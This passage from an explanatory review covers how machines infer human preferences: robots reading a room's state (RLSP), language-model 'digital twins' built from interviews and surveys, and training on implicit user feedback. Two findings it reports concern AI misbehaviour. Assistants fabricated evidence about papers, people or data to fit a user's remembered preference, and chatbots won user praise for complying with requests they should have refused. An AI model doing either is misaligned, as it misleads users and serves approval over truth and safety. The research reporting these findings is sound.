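It then looks for the weights that make this sum as large as possible.

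Suppose the owner has crossed the room ten times. If she doesn't care about the vase and has a 50% chance of breaking it on each crossing, the chance that it survives all ten is about 1 in 1,000. If she does care and has only a 1% chance of breaking it each time, the chance is about 90%. The intact vase is therefore about 900 times as likely if she cares. If the room also has a carpet that looks the same whether or not she walks on it, the robot learns little about whether she cares about carpets.

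To find the best weights, the robot starts with a guess and improves it step by step. It compares the features in the histories that could have led to this room with the features it would expect from an owner who had the guessed weights. More probable histories count for more. If the guessed weights favor breaking vases, the expected histories contain broken vases but the ones that could have led to this room don't, so the robot lowers the weight on broken vases. In a small room, the robot can use dynamic programming to do this calculation without listing every history separately.

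### Five small rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in simulated grid rooms, adding the inferred reward to the reward for the stated task. They compared it with a robot that followed only the stated task and with two that were also penalised for changing the room. One was penalised for any difference between the room's features and how it had found them. The other used relative reachability, a measure from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018), which penalises a robot for making states of the room harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs a large penalty because no later action can repair it.

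| Room | Stated task only | Penalty for any difference | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train on a track | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples and a basket | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, task mentions the train | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
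| Batteries, task doesn't mention the train | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from the owner's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train moves around its track by itself and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot penalized for any change broke the train immediately, because breaking it kept it in the same place. RLSP put no weight on the train's location, because the train would have moved regardless of what the owner wanted.

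In the apple room, the robot had no stated task. The basket was empty at the start of the owner's history and held two apples when the robot arrived. Using RLSP, the robot inferred that she wanted apples there and went on picking them. Neither penalty could produce this behaviour, because a penalty gives a robot no reason to start anything.

In the battery room, the train stops unless someone puts in a new battery every ten steps. The owner had used one of her two batteries, and the train was running. Under both penalties, using up the other battery counted as damage. RLSP inferred that she wanted the train to run, and the robot delivered the battery. It also inferred, wrongly, that she disliked having batteries around, because the room would look the same whether or not she disliked them.

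### The vase that nobody walked past

In the last room, the vase stands far from the owner's route to her door but on the robot's route. RLSP gave broken vases a weight close to zero, and the robot broke the vase.

The inference was correct given the evidence. Suppose an owner who doesn't care about the vase would go near it on one crossing in 1,000 and break it half of those times. The vase would have a 99.5% chance of surviving ten crossings, almost the same as if she treasured it. The real owner would presumably still be upset to lose it. She never mentioned the vase because nothing had ever threatened it, and for the same reason the room contains almost no evidence of how she feels about it.

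Both penalties save this vase because they don't depend on evidence about what she wants. But they also discourage changes she would welcome, such as using the battery.

RLSP did avoid the vase when Shah and colleagues withheld the owner's starting position and had the robot treat every starting state as equally likely. The robot's inference then included walks from the purple door to the owner's door, which would have passed through the vase, so the intact vase counted as evidence that she cared about it. She had not taken any of those walks, and the robot avoided the vase because it had less information about her.

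A second vase on her usual route would also have helped. The designers had given the robot one feature for the number of broken vases, so whatever it learned about one vase would apply to all of them.

### What the designers supplied

Nobody gave the robot feedback, but the designers gave it a lot of other information.

The researchers gave the robot the dynamics, meaning how the room responds to each action. Without these, it could not know that vases stay broken or that trains move by themselves. Dynamics are facts about the world, and a robot could in principle learn them without any information about what people want.

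They also supplied a model of the owner as a single, noisily rational person who had been acting for T steps. T is a factual assumption. The robot learned little when the assumed T was too short. When it was too long, the robot still learned what not to break but underestimated the owner's interest in apples, since someone who picks only two in 100 steps can't want them much. Her rationality is a normative assumption, since an anti-rational owner who wanted the vase smashed could leave the room in exactly the same state.

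The features are harder to classify, and Shah was unsure whether good ones are more like facts or more like values. Without a restricted list of features, the robot could learn a degenerate reward function, like those in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, that rewards only the room's exact current state. But a designer who puts broken vases on the list has already decided that an owner might care about them.

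The last item is λ, the weight on the stated task relative to the inferred reward. It determines how much the state in which she left the room should override her current request. The researchers tuned it for every method. When some of them reran the rooms in 2021, they knew the stated task had been designed to cause bad behaviour, so they raised the influence of the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. In a real home, nobody would know in advance that the instruction was bad.

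The model of the owner's rationality, the choice of features and λ are all human judgments about preferences, but designers make them, rather than the owner. She is the best person to settle conflicts between the two rewards, which λ otherwise settles. Shah and Krasheninnikov say the robot should ideally detect such conflicts and ask her, and they call adding the rewards together a simple heuristic.

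### Learned features

Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried to remove some of this handwork in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, the paper behind the blog post with the house of cards. Their method, Deep RLSP, was meant for settings with too many possible histories to add up. It samples likely histories by working backwards from the present state. One neural network predicts which action led to that state, another predicts the state before that action, and the two alternate. The program then simulates forwards from the predicted starting point, using behaviour that suits the current weights, and adjusts the weights to make the two sets of histories more alike.

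Another network learned the features by compressing and reconstructing states from random movements, without human labels. This separate step was necessary because one observed state contains too little information to show which features matter.

They tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots, including a running one called Cheetah. The observed states came from programs already trained to do the task, not from anything a person had arranged, and included the speed and position of every joint. From one state of Cheetah running forwards, Deep RLSP learned behaviour that scored 4,591 on average, compared with 13,236 for the program it was observing. A much simpler method, which just rewarded states similar to the observed one, scored 6,466. For running backwards, the simpler method scored 12,443 and Deep RLSP scored 5,730. A snapshot of a running robot that includes speeds apparently specifies the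 task almost completely, so there was little need to reconstruct the past.

Simulating the past mattered more for harder skills. From a single state, Deep RLSP learned a rough version of balancing Cheetah on its front leg, and the simple method did not come close. Deep RLSP also reproduced the original results in the five rooms, but only after the researchers put the handwritten features back. It needed them because a door in a grid room is just a location, and nothing in random movement marks it as important.

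*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* reports that simulated histories longer than ten steps made the results worse, because errors in the backward models accumulated. Ten steps may be too few to cover the history of a real room, which its owner could have spent years arranging.

Later work suggests that people can supply useful features without naming them. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed people three movements of a robot arm and asked which two were most alike. In simulation, with enough answers, features learned this way predicted what mattered better than features from the kind of compression network Deep RLSP used. In a study with ten participants, the learned features were about twice as predictive as those of an untrained network. But the researchers had told the participants which two features mattered, so the study doesn't show that the method can discover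 features nobody has thought of.

### Reading preferences from an agent's network

Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, looked for knowledge of human preferences inside a trained agent. Wichers reasoned that to reach its own goals, an agent that deals with people has to learn something about what they want, and that extracting this knowledge might be easier than teaching it from scratch.

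In the experiment, an agent collected apples near a simulated human. If it took too many, the human became angry and began taking them back. The agent could switch on an electric fence to scare the human away, but it was penalized for using the fence, so the best strategy was to wait to switch it on until the human was about to get angry. Wichers then trained a small network to tell from the agent's internal activity whether the human was content. The network scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a network trained on images of the scene scored 0.80. In a version where the agent lost nothing when the human took apples, using the agent's internal activity gave a score of 0.79, no better than using images.

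The agent learned about the human only when the knowledge was useful to it, and it used that knowledge to time the electric fence. Extracting the information also took 50 labelled examples of when the human was content, which people would have to provide in a real setting. Wichers proposed using the result as a reward for training a more helpful agent but did not test this.

### A starting point for asking

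Shah considers RLSP fragile and expects slight errors in the dynamics, the features or the list of possible actions to cause large errors in the inferred reward. For example, a robot that can recognise dust but doesn't know that it settles by itself would conclude that the owner wanted a dusty vase. The algorithm also treats the observed room as the end of the owner's plans, so a robot that arrives the day before she moves house could infer that she likes living among boxes. Shah guesses that recording many people's behaviour and applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would work better in practice, because it uses far more data.

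Lindner and colleagues point out that if Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, the mess doesn't show how clean he would like it to be. In a 2020 dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls the general problem a "status quo bias", meaning that the inferred reward strongly favours leaving everything as it is. In the dissertation's approach, the robot uses the room to form initial beliefs about what the owner wants, then updates them as it interacts with her.

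More recent work on tidying robots supports combining the state of the room with other evidence. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 people arrange household objects in pictures of fridges, pantries and other storage. They then removed some of the objects and tested whether programs could put them back where the person had placed them. A program that used only the objects still on the shelves got 37% right, or 31% in kinds of storage it had not been trained on. One that also used the person's earlier arrangements got 59%. The second program also used GPT-4, a language model that already had general knowledge about where things go, which may explain part of the gap. People were also inconsistent, and one put the peanut butter on different shelves at different times.

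*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Fashae, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes preferences for arranging objects in terms that people can recognise, such as keeping often-used items within reach or storing items for the same task together. The planner in the study arranged objects much as participants did, but it used preferences that came from the participants.

Language-model agents can look for similar clues on a phone. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 requests in a simulated iPhone, each with unstated requirements discoverable by checking settings or files. In one, a user wants to share a colleague's earbuds to listen to a podcast. The agent should notice that the sound is set almost entirely to the right and centre it so that both people can hear. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of cases. The researchers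 had kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed, which lowers the scores, and stronger models have come out since. Agents often failed because they acted without first checking the phone. *AURA* (2026) addresses this by having the agent first estimate how far the literal request falls short of what the user probably needs, then decide how much to check.

These agents rely on what language models have learned about people in general, rather than reconstructing how the phone came to be in its current state. This lets them infer that two people sharing earbuds both want to hear. The test didn't let them ask the user anything, so they could only guess when the phone contained no clue.

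## Language models that predict a person's answers from their records

A "digital twin" is a language model that receives records about one real person, such as survey answers, interview transcripts and old posts, and predicts how that person would answer new questions. Companies already sell twins for market research. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, also mention twins that could negotiate, work or date on someone's behalf. Such a twin would have to correctly infer preferences the person had never mentioned.

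### How researchers build a twin

Most digital twins need no extra training. Researchers put a person's records into the model's prompt, add a new question with its answer options, and ask the model which option the person chose.

The best-known study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), built AI simulations of 1,052 US adults. Each participant first spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer, which used a script from the American Voices Project, a US research programme that collects life stories. The script opened with "tell me the story of your life" and went on to family, work, health, money and politics. After each reply, GPT-4o either generated a follow-up question or moved on. An average interview included 82 follow-ups and about 6,500 words from the participant.

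Participants then completed a personality questionnaire and the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. They also played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

The researchers made several twins of each person. One had only the person's age, gender, race, political ideology and party. Another had a short paragraph the person had written about themselves. The others had the person's survey answers, the interview, or both. When a twin had survey answers, the researchers left out the one it had to predict. They also dropped 27 survey questions that were worded almost the same as questions in the interview.

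### Scoring a twin against the person's own consistency

People do not always give the same answer twice, so a twin that misses some answers may be about as accurate as possible. Normalised accuracy allows for this by dividing the twin's accuracy by the person's consistency. Suppose Ruth answers 100 questions and repeats 80 of those answers two weeks later. If her twin matches 70 of her original answers, its normalised accuracy is 70/80, or 0.875.

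Dividing a twin's accuracy by the participants' own consistency makes even weak predictions look good. In Park and colleagues' sample, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers. A program that gave everyone the most common answer to each question would match 59.3%, so it would score about 0.75 without any information about the person. A more informative measure is how much of the gap between 59.3% and 79.5% a twin closes. The twins built from interviews reached 69.4%, which closes half of it.

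Normalised accuracy can exceed 1. If Ruth says yes to a question four times out of five, at random, two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 1.18 (0.8 / 0.68).

The measure also treats every changed answer as noise. Ruth may have misread the question, changed her mind, or had no opinion until someone asked. In the last case, Ruth had no settled preference for the twin to match, but a count of repeated answers cannot distinguish between these cases.

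### What two hours of interview add

The study's main result has changed between versions. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the original figure of 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites later figures for the General Social Survey: 0.83 from interviews, 0.86 with surveys added and 0.74 from demographics. The latest version of the study puts the demographic score at 0.71 and repeats the whole analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. In this table, normalised accuracy is in brackets.

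| What the twin had | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Five demographic facts | 56.2% (0.71) | 60.4% (0.77) |
| A self-written paragraph | 56.2% (0.71) | 59.7% (0.76) |
| Survey answers | 64.9% (0.82) | 69.3% (0.88) |
| Interview | 65.6% (0.83) | 69.4% (0.88) |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% (0.86) | 72.8% (0.92) |

Even with the newer model, predictions from demographic facts were little better than always guessing the most common answer. The interview added about nine percentage points with either model, so a better model did not make up for missing information about the person.

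Some of that gain came from answers that participants had already given in passing. When Park and colleagues had Opus 5.5 check 200 transcripts, it found that participants had stated the answer to about 10% of the survey questions and stated or implied it for 41%. Being on disability benefits for 17 years, for example, implies that someone probably has no supervisor at work. But participants stated or implied only about a quarter of the answers on political, social and moral attitudes, and almost never stated them. For most of these questions, the twin had to rely more on general knowledge of what similar people think.

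The twins' predictions were worse for the economic games. In one game, participants received $5 and decided how much to give to another participant. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' predictions were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, depending on the records used. Using the average choice as the prediction for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' second choices differed from their first by 0.21. The normalised score uses correlation for the games. Interview twins scored 0.66 with GPT-4o and 0.48 with Opus 5.5.

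The twins' predicted choices were also closer than people's actual choices to the ones that earn the most money. Language models similarly overestimated people's rationality in Liu and colleagues' gambling tests. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. If so, a twin built from what people say will predict some of their behavior poorly, however long the interview.

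### The funhouse mirrors study

Peng and colleagues got much weaker results from a different kind of record. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Olivier Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. It contains more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions on subjects including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Toubia and colleagues had reported that digital twins built from these answers predicted people's responses with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which people gave the same answers when asked again. They had not compared these twins with twins built from demographics alone.

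Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer. On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one step out of six, so it scores 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833.

| What the twin had | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
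|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| The full set of answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The difference between 0.746 and 0.748 was not statistically significant. The full records did improve the correlation, which measures whether people who answered higher than others had twins that also answered higher. But the correlation was still weak, at 0.20, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

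Park and colleagues' correlations are much higher, partly because they calculated them differently. For each person, they checked whether the twin's answers were high and low on the same questions as the person's own. A twin can do well on this measure just by predicting what people generally do in each game. In their GPT-4o results, interview twins had an average correlation of 0.51 on the economic games when calculated this way, but only 0.09 when calculated across people within each game, as Peng and colleagues do. The twins' predictions reflected the differences between games but very little of the differences between players.

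Peng and colleagues identified five distortions in their twins. Park and colleagues later tested for the same ones.

| Distortion | What goes wrong | What Park and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | The twin resembles a generic answer more than the person | Demographic twins matched generic answers 75% of the time and the person 61%. With interviews and surveys, the figures were 64% and 73%. |
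| Stereotyping | The twin follows the person's demographic group | Twins built from a self-written paragraph leaned 15.6 points towards the group. Those with interviews and surveys leaned 3.6 points towards the person. |
| Representation bias | Twins are more accurate for some groups than for others | Interviews and surveys cut the gap between education levels from 6.9 points to 2.7. |
| Ideological bias | Predictions shift towards liberal or conservative answers | The shift was close to zero with either kind of record. |
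| Hyper-rationality | The twin chooses more rationally than people do | Interviews and surveys made no measurable difference. |

So richer records can correct several of these problems, at least on the General Social Survey. The difference in test questions probably explains more of the disagreement between the two studies than the newer model does. Park and colleagues mostly tested twins on subjects close to those in their records, while Peng and colleagues tested them on new tasks. The newer model is unlikely to be the main reason, because interviews helped GPT-4o just as much.

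### When a low average error means little

A twin can have a small average error without capturing anything about a particular person. Suppose ten people take a personality test scored from 1 to 5, and eight score 3, one scores 1 and one scores 5. A program that predicts 3 for everyone is off by only 0.4 points on average, even though it cannot tell any of them apart.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem by measuring accuracy separately for people with low, middling and high personality trait scores. Four models predicted each person's answers to a 60-item personality questionnaire from their Facebook posts. The predictions were most accurate for people near the middle. For people at the extremes, they often stayed near the centre of the scale, or were good at one end and poor at the other. The models were not consistently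 more accurate with the posts than without them, and adding more posts did not reliably reduce the error. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old, so current ones might predict more accurately from the same posts.

A digital twin that predicts average views instead of the person's own is worst for people with unusual preferences. If it assumes an average attitude to punctuality, it will serve most travellers well enough, but it will keep booking tight connections for someone who dreads being late.

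### Which records help most

Kinzinger and Hartmann found larger gains from personal records than Peng and colleagues did. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has followed households for 41 years. Accuracy and correlation both rose as the twins received more answers, though each addition helped less than the one before. The best accuracy was 78.8%, and the best correlation across people was 0.59, about three times Peng and colleagues' figure. But the test questions came from the same panel as the records, so many of them were probably similar to questions whose answers the twin already had.

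Park and colleagues tested how much answers to related questions help GPT-4o predict the survey answers of 100 participants. When the model had all of a person's other survey answers, it got 64.3% right. When the researchers withheld the whole block of related questions, accuracy fell to 60.2%. Given interviews with the same people instead, the model got 64.0% right. Surveys may therefore be as good as interviews for predicting more survey answers, while interviews may be better for subjects the survey did not cover.

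In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether follow-up questions from an AI interviewer make digital twins more accurate. They randomly assigned homeowners to a spoken interview about windows and doors, either with an AI that asked follow-up questions or with the same fixed questions for everyone. The AI-led interviews produced longer and deeper answers, but twins built from them were no better at predicting reactions to new adverts and marketing claims. Both kinds of twin predicted better than demographics did.

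Comparing people's explanations with their twins' showed two sources of error. Some test questions were far from anything the interview had covered, and the twin predicted ratings better when given the person's response to one similar advert or mailer. The twins' explanations were also more deliberate than those of the people, who often reacted quickly and intuitively, especially to images and videos.

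More text about a person is not always useful for predicting their answers. In Park and colleagues' study, removing a random 80% of the interview lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, used the part of Twin-2K-500 in which people say whether they would buy a product at a given price, such as a box of 30 juice pouches for $9.43. People repeated their own answers 85% of the time. In one survey wave, a small model correctly predicted 57% of the answers from the full survey transcript, and 62% from a short profile of how much each person restrains their spending and how much they like distinctive brands, plus rules for when each trait matters.

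The twins' normalised accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.59 for random guessing on the same questions. They were not very good at predicting whether someone would buy juice at a certain price, which is close to what a shopping assistant needs to do.

### What an accurate twin would not settle

These twins might improve a great deal. A perfect twin of Dana, the midnight scroller, would predict both that she will watch another video and that she will say the next day that she regrets it. But as the impossibility proof implies, those predictions would not settle whether an assistant should act on her choice to watch or on her stated regret.

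Researchers count it as a success when a digital twin copies a person's mistakes. Kinzinger and Hartmann say that a realistic twin should reproduce someone's characteristic gaps and biases. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026), 80 of the 120 scored answers came from experiments on cognitive biases, such as letting money already spent affect a decision. A twin could lose points for giving the answer the person would choose after thinking it over. This scoring is right for research on how people decide, but an assistant spending someone's money would not help them by copying every error.

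A model that predicted a person's answers perfectly would reproduce the preference reversals in Lichtenstein and Slovic's gambling experiments. If someone used it to find out which bet the person really preferred, the result would depend on whether they asked it to choose between the bets or to price them.

Ye and colleagues tried something similar to separating the mistakes from the values inside the twin, but for a different purpose. They had a model sort each person's survey answers into background, decision procedure, and evaluation (what the person values). Predictions from these profiles were a little over one percentage point more accurate than predictions from the full transcript. Most of the gain came from the part on values, which helped predict purchases but made no significant difference on the bias questions.

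That is useful evidence that some answers reveal more about what people value than others do. But the researchers decided in advance what belonged under each heading. They also found that deleting the headings from the finished profiles made no significant difference to accuracy, so accurate predictions cannot show that the profiles label the right things as values.

The evidence so far also covers only part of what a model would need to do to stand in for someone. *Identity from the Outside*, a 2026 research proposal on AI copies of people's personalities, calls Park and colleagues' study the strongest evidence yet that a model can match a particular person. But the proposal notes that the study compares recorded answers and does not test whether the model would convince people who know the person well or stay accurate over the years.

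These results depended on people's active participation. The Facebook posts came closest to data that people leave behind without taking part, and they helped least. Park and colleagues' participants received $60 for the interview and first round of tests, and answered dozens of follow-up questions asking for more detail. The German panel had questioned people for decades. A system with that much of someone's time could also ask which of their answers they would stand by, or how they want a particular task done. Park and colleagues' interview script ended by asking what people valued most in their lives, but it allowed 80 seconds for that question, compared with more than ten minutes for their life story.

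## Feedback that users leave without being asked

Participants in the digital twin studies spent hours answering questions about themselves. Chatbot users reveal some of what they want just by using the product. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and gets one with bacon may reply that it should be vegan, ask again in different words, or press the thumbs-down button. Such signs of approval or dissatisfaction are implicit feedback, because nobody asked the user to give them. (Some researchers count button presses as explicit feedback, although users volunteer those too.)

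Only 1 to 3% of users press the feedback buttons, according to *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Ordinary conversation is much more plentiful, and researchers can study it in two public collections. WildChat contains conversations from people who used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site for comparing models, so its conversations are shorter and include more odd or ill-defined tasks.

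### When users complain and when they praise

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 of these conversations. They counted praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, saying the answer is wrong, saying how to correct it, and asking for something the answer left out. Users gave feedback in their second message in 30 of 34 WildChat and 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations. More than half of later messages also contained feedback, and praise was rare.

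These counts depend on a broad definition that treats any rephrased request as a complaint. For the WildFeedback dataset, GPT-4 scored 88,920 WildChat conversations for satisfaction. About 12% showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. Feedback can also be hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, detected only 36% of the messages that Liu and colleagues had marked as feedback, and about 40% of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

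Praise was a poor guide to good answers. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and when Liu and colleagues read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would reward some of this compliance too.

### Using what the complaint says

The simplest way to train on feedback is to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. This ignores what the user wrote. Someone who replies "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" is criticising the answer but also describing a better one.

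Liu and colleagues used this information by giving GPT-4o-mini the original request, the disappointing answer and the complaint, and having it write a new answer. They then trained two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate the new answers. Since GPT-4o-mini would probably have done better than the original chatbot anyway, they also had it answer the same requests without seeing the complaints. These are the results for training on WildChat, where higher scores are better:

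| Training data | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

MT-Bench consists of 80 short questions written by people, and WildBench consists of longer, more complex requests from real users. Of the three kinds of training, the one that used the complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. With LMSYS conversations, using the complaints again lowered the WildBench scores, and it improved the MT-Bench score only for Vicuna.

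Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Training on past failures may help with easy tasks but not with much harder ones. Alternatively, WildBench requests may already spell out what the user wants, and training the models to infer implicit preferences may have made them follow those instructions less closely.

The scoring may also be at fault. Both benchmarks rely on an AI judge. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that such judges often miss the improvement. They planted errors in good answers, for example by changing a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only inactive ones. A model then revised each answer with or without feedback explaining the fix. Gemini 3 Flash corrected 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B corrected 77.9% with feedback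 and 42.7% without it.

The researchers then took the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, and had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which revision was better. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, the stronger model chose the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. This fell to 34% with complaints from real conversations. The 34% figure is less reliable because human checkers often disagreed with the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had resolved a real complaint. The experiment involved no training, so it can't show how much of the WildBench drop came from the judge, but it does make benchmark scores weaker evidence that complaints are useless.

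The correction about the vegan recipe is useful to the person who made it, but a model trained on it might start giving everyone vegan pasta recipes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to sort real complaints, and it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The rest were mostly useful, if at all, for learning about one user.

### Training on dissatisfaction

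A model can also learn from a complaint without anyone rewriting the answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who wants a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies that yes, water is wet, and the user objects that they had asked for yes or no only. The method shows the model this objection and calculates how likely it would now be to write each word of its original answer. The training signal for word i is

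Aᵢ = log [P(word i | conversation, complaint) / P(word i | conversation)],

where both probabilities also take account of the words before it. Suppose the model gave "water" a probability of 0.6 at first and 0.03 after seeing the complaint. The signal is ln(0.03/0.6), or about −3, so training makes the word less likely in that position. "Yes" is about as likely as before and hardly changes.

After training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, Qwen3-8B improved on every benchmark tested, including a set of hard questions, where its score rose from 14.0 to 15.5. This suggests that complaints can help with difficult tasks too, at least a little, although the smaller Qwen3-4B lost about one point on the hard questions while gaining eight on another benchmark. The method assumes that the model already understands what the user meant, so the model can't learn from a complaint it misreads.

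DRIFT learns from users' dissatisfaction, which is more common than satisfaction. Each training example pairs a real answer that a user complained about with a preferred answer to the same request. The current model writes the preferred answer after reading the whole conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to improve. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the improved model then writes new answers for the next round.

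Training a 7-billion-parameter model for two rounds on about 11,000 conversations with dissatisfied users raised its WildBench score from 48.7 to 51.7. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. With a rival method that used answers users had liked as the preferred examples, the WildBench score fell to 37.9 after two rounds.

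It is less clear how much DRIFT learned about what users wanted. When Wang and colleagues withheld the complaints from the model as it wrote new answers, the results were only slightly worse. Most of the benefit seems to have come from identifying the answers that disappointed users rather than from what their complaints said. The disappointing answers also came from older GPT models, and no user checked whether the new answers were better.

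### Carrying corrections over to new tasks

Developers can instead use corrections to adapt an assistant to the person who made them. To do this, they need to distinguish lasting preferences from requests that concern only the current task. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026) assume in *UPSHIFT* that whatever recurs across a user's conversations reflects the user's lasting preferences. Their method measures how a model's internal activity changes between its first answer and its revised one, averages that change over many conversations, and adds the average to the model's activity when it answers a new question. In their test, 40 simulated users tended to prefer the resulting answers, but another language model played those users, so the assumption still needs to be tested with real people.

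*ProcessPrefBench* (Yang and Liu, 2026) used real conversations, though from only two people, both knowledge workers who corrected an AI reading assistant as they used it over three months. In April, one of them redirected a product analysis away from market share and towards who used the product and how. Six weeks later, the same person asked about a different product without repeating the correction, which a good assistant would presumably have remembered.

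The benchmark contains 66 such pairs of tasks. The two users decided which corrections expressed a lasting standard and which later tasks it should apply to, so humans did the hardest part of the inference. Three models then answered the later questions with no history, with the full earlier conversation, or with a short summary of the preference. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it met the preference. The full conversation raised the average score by 0.20 and the summary by 0.24. Even with the summary, the best model averaged only 1.23 out of 2.

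The share of answers containing fabricated evidence also rose, from 5.8% with no history to 10.1% with the full conversation and 10.4% with the summary. These answers made specific claims about papers, people or data that the materials for the new task did not support. In the examples Yang and Liu describe, the invented details were what the user's preference called for. If a user has asked for concrete evidence in the past, the model may invent some when none exists.

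GPT-4o, one of the three models, showed no increase. Yang and Liu also warn that they checked the AI judge on only 30 answers, too few to confirm the difference in fabrication. Even so, the result shows why accuracy needs to be checked separately from fit with a user's preferences. The user who corrected the product analysis wanted a different kind of answer but still expected it to be true, and probably wouldn't have thought to say so.

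### What the mouse and eyes reveal

A person who reads an answer and moves on without comment may still show what they thought of it through their mouse and eye movements. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected 1,336 questions from 59 paid online workers talking to chatbots about topics they had chosen. About ten times a second, their website recorded the position of the mouse and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

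For 695 of the questions, workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. The researchers trained a reward model to predict their choice from features such as how long the worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred.

| What the program used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | about 50% |
| The text of the question and answers | 55% |
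| Gaze, without the mouse | 61% |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% |

In 100 comparisons, the program makes about five more correct predictions than guessing would with the text, and about 14 more with the mouse and gaze data, which still leaves 36 wrong. The text helped little because all the answers came from capable models and few had obvious faults. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6, reading both answers, predicted only 53% of the choices correctly.

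The 64% may also be a little high, because the researchers selected the 50 most useful features using all their data, including the comparisons they later tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. The setting also differed somewhat from ordinary use, since workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and knew they would have to judge the answers. In ordinary use, a long look at an answer could mean that it is interesting or confusing.

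Chang and colleagues obtained the workers' consent, stored no video and anonymised their identities. They warn that their results could encourage companies to track mouse or eye movements without permission. Users choose whether to press a thumbs-up button, but few would think to control their mouse while reading about an illness or a divorce, and a website can record its movements without turning on a camera. Webcam tracking, the more intrusive measurement, improved accuracy by less than two percentage points over the mouse alone, and small models trained on the program's predictions improved more when the program did not use gaze data.

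### Hearts and goodbyes

One-click ratings look easier to interpret than mouse movements. Meta's chatbot lets users put a heart on a message, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive hearts. They then used this model to train a chatbot, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

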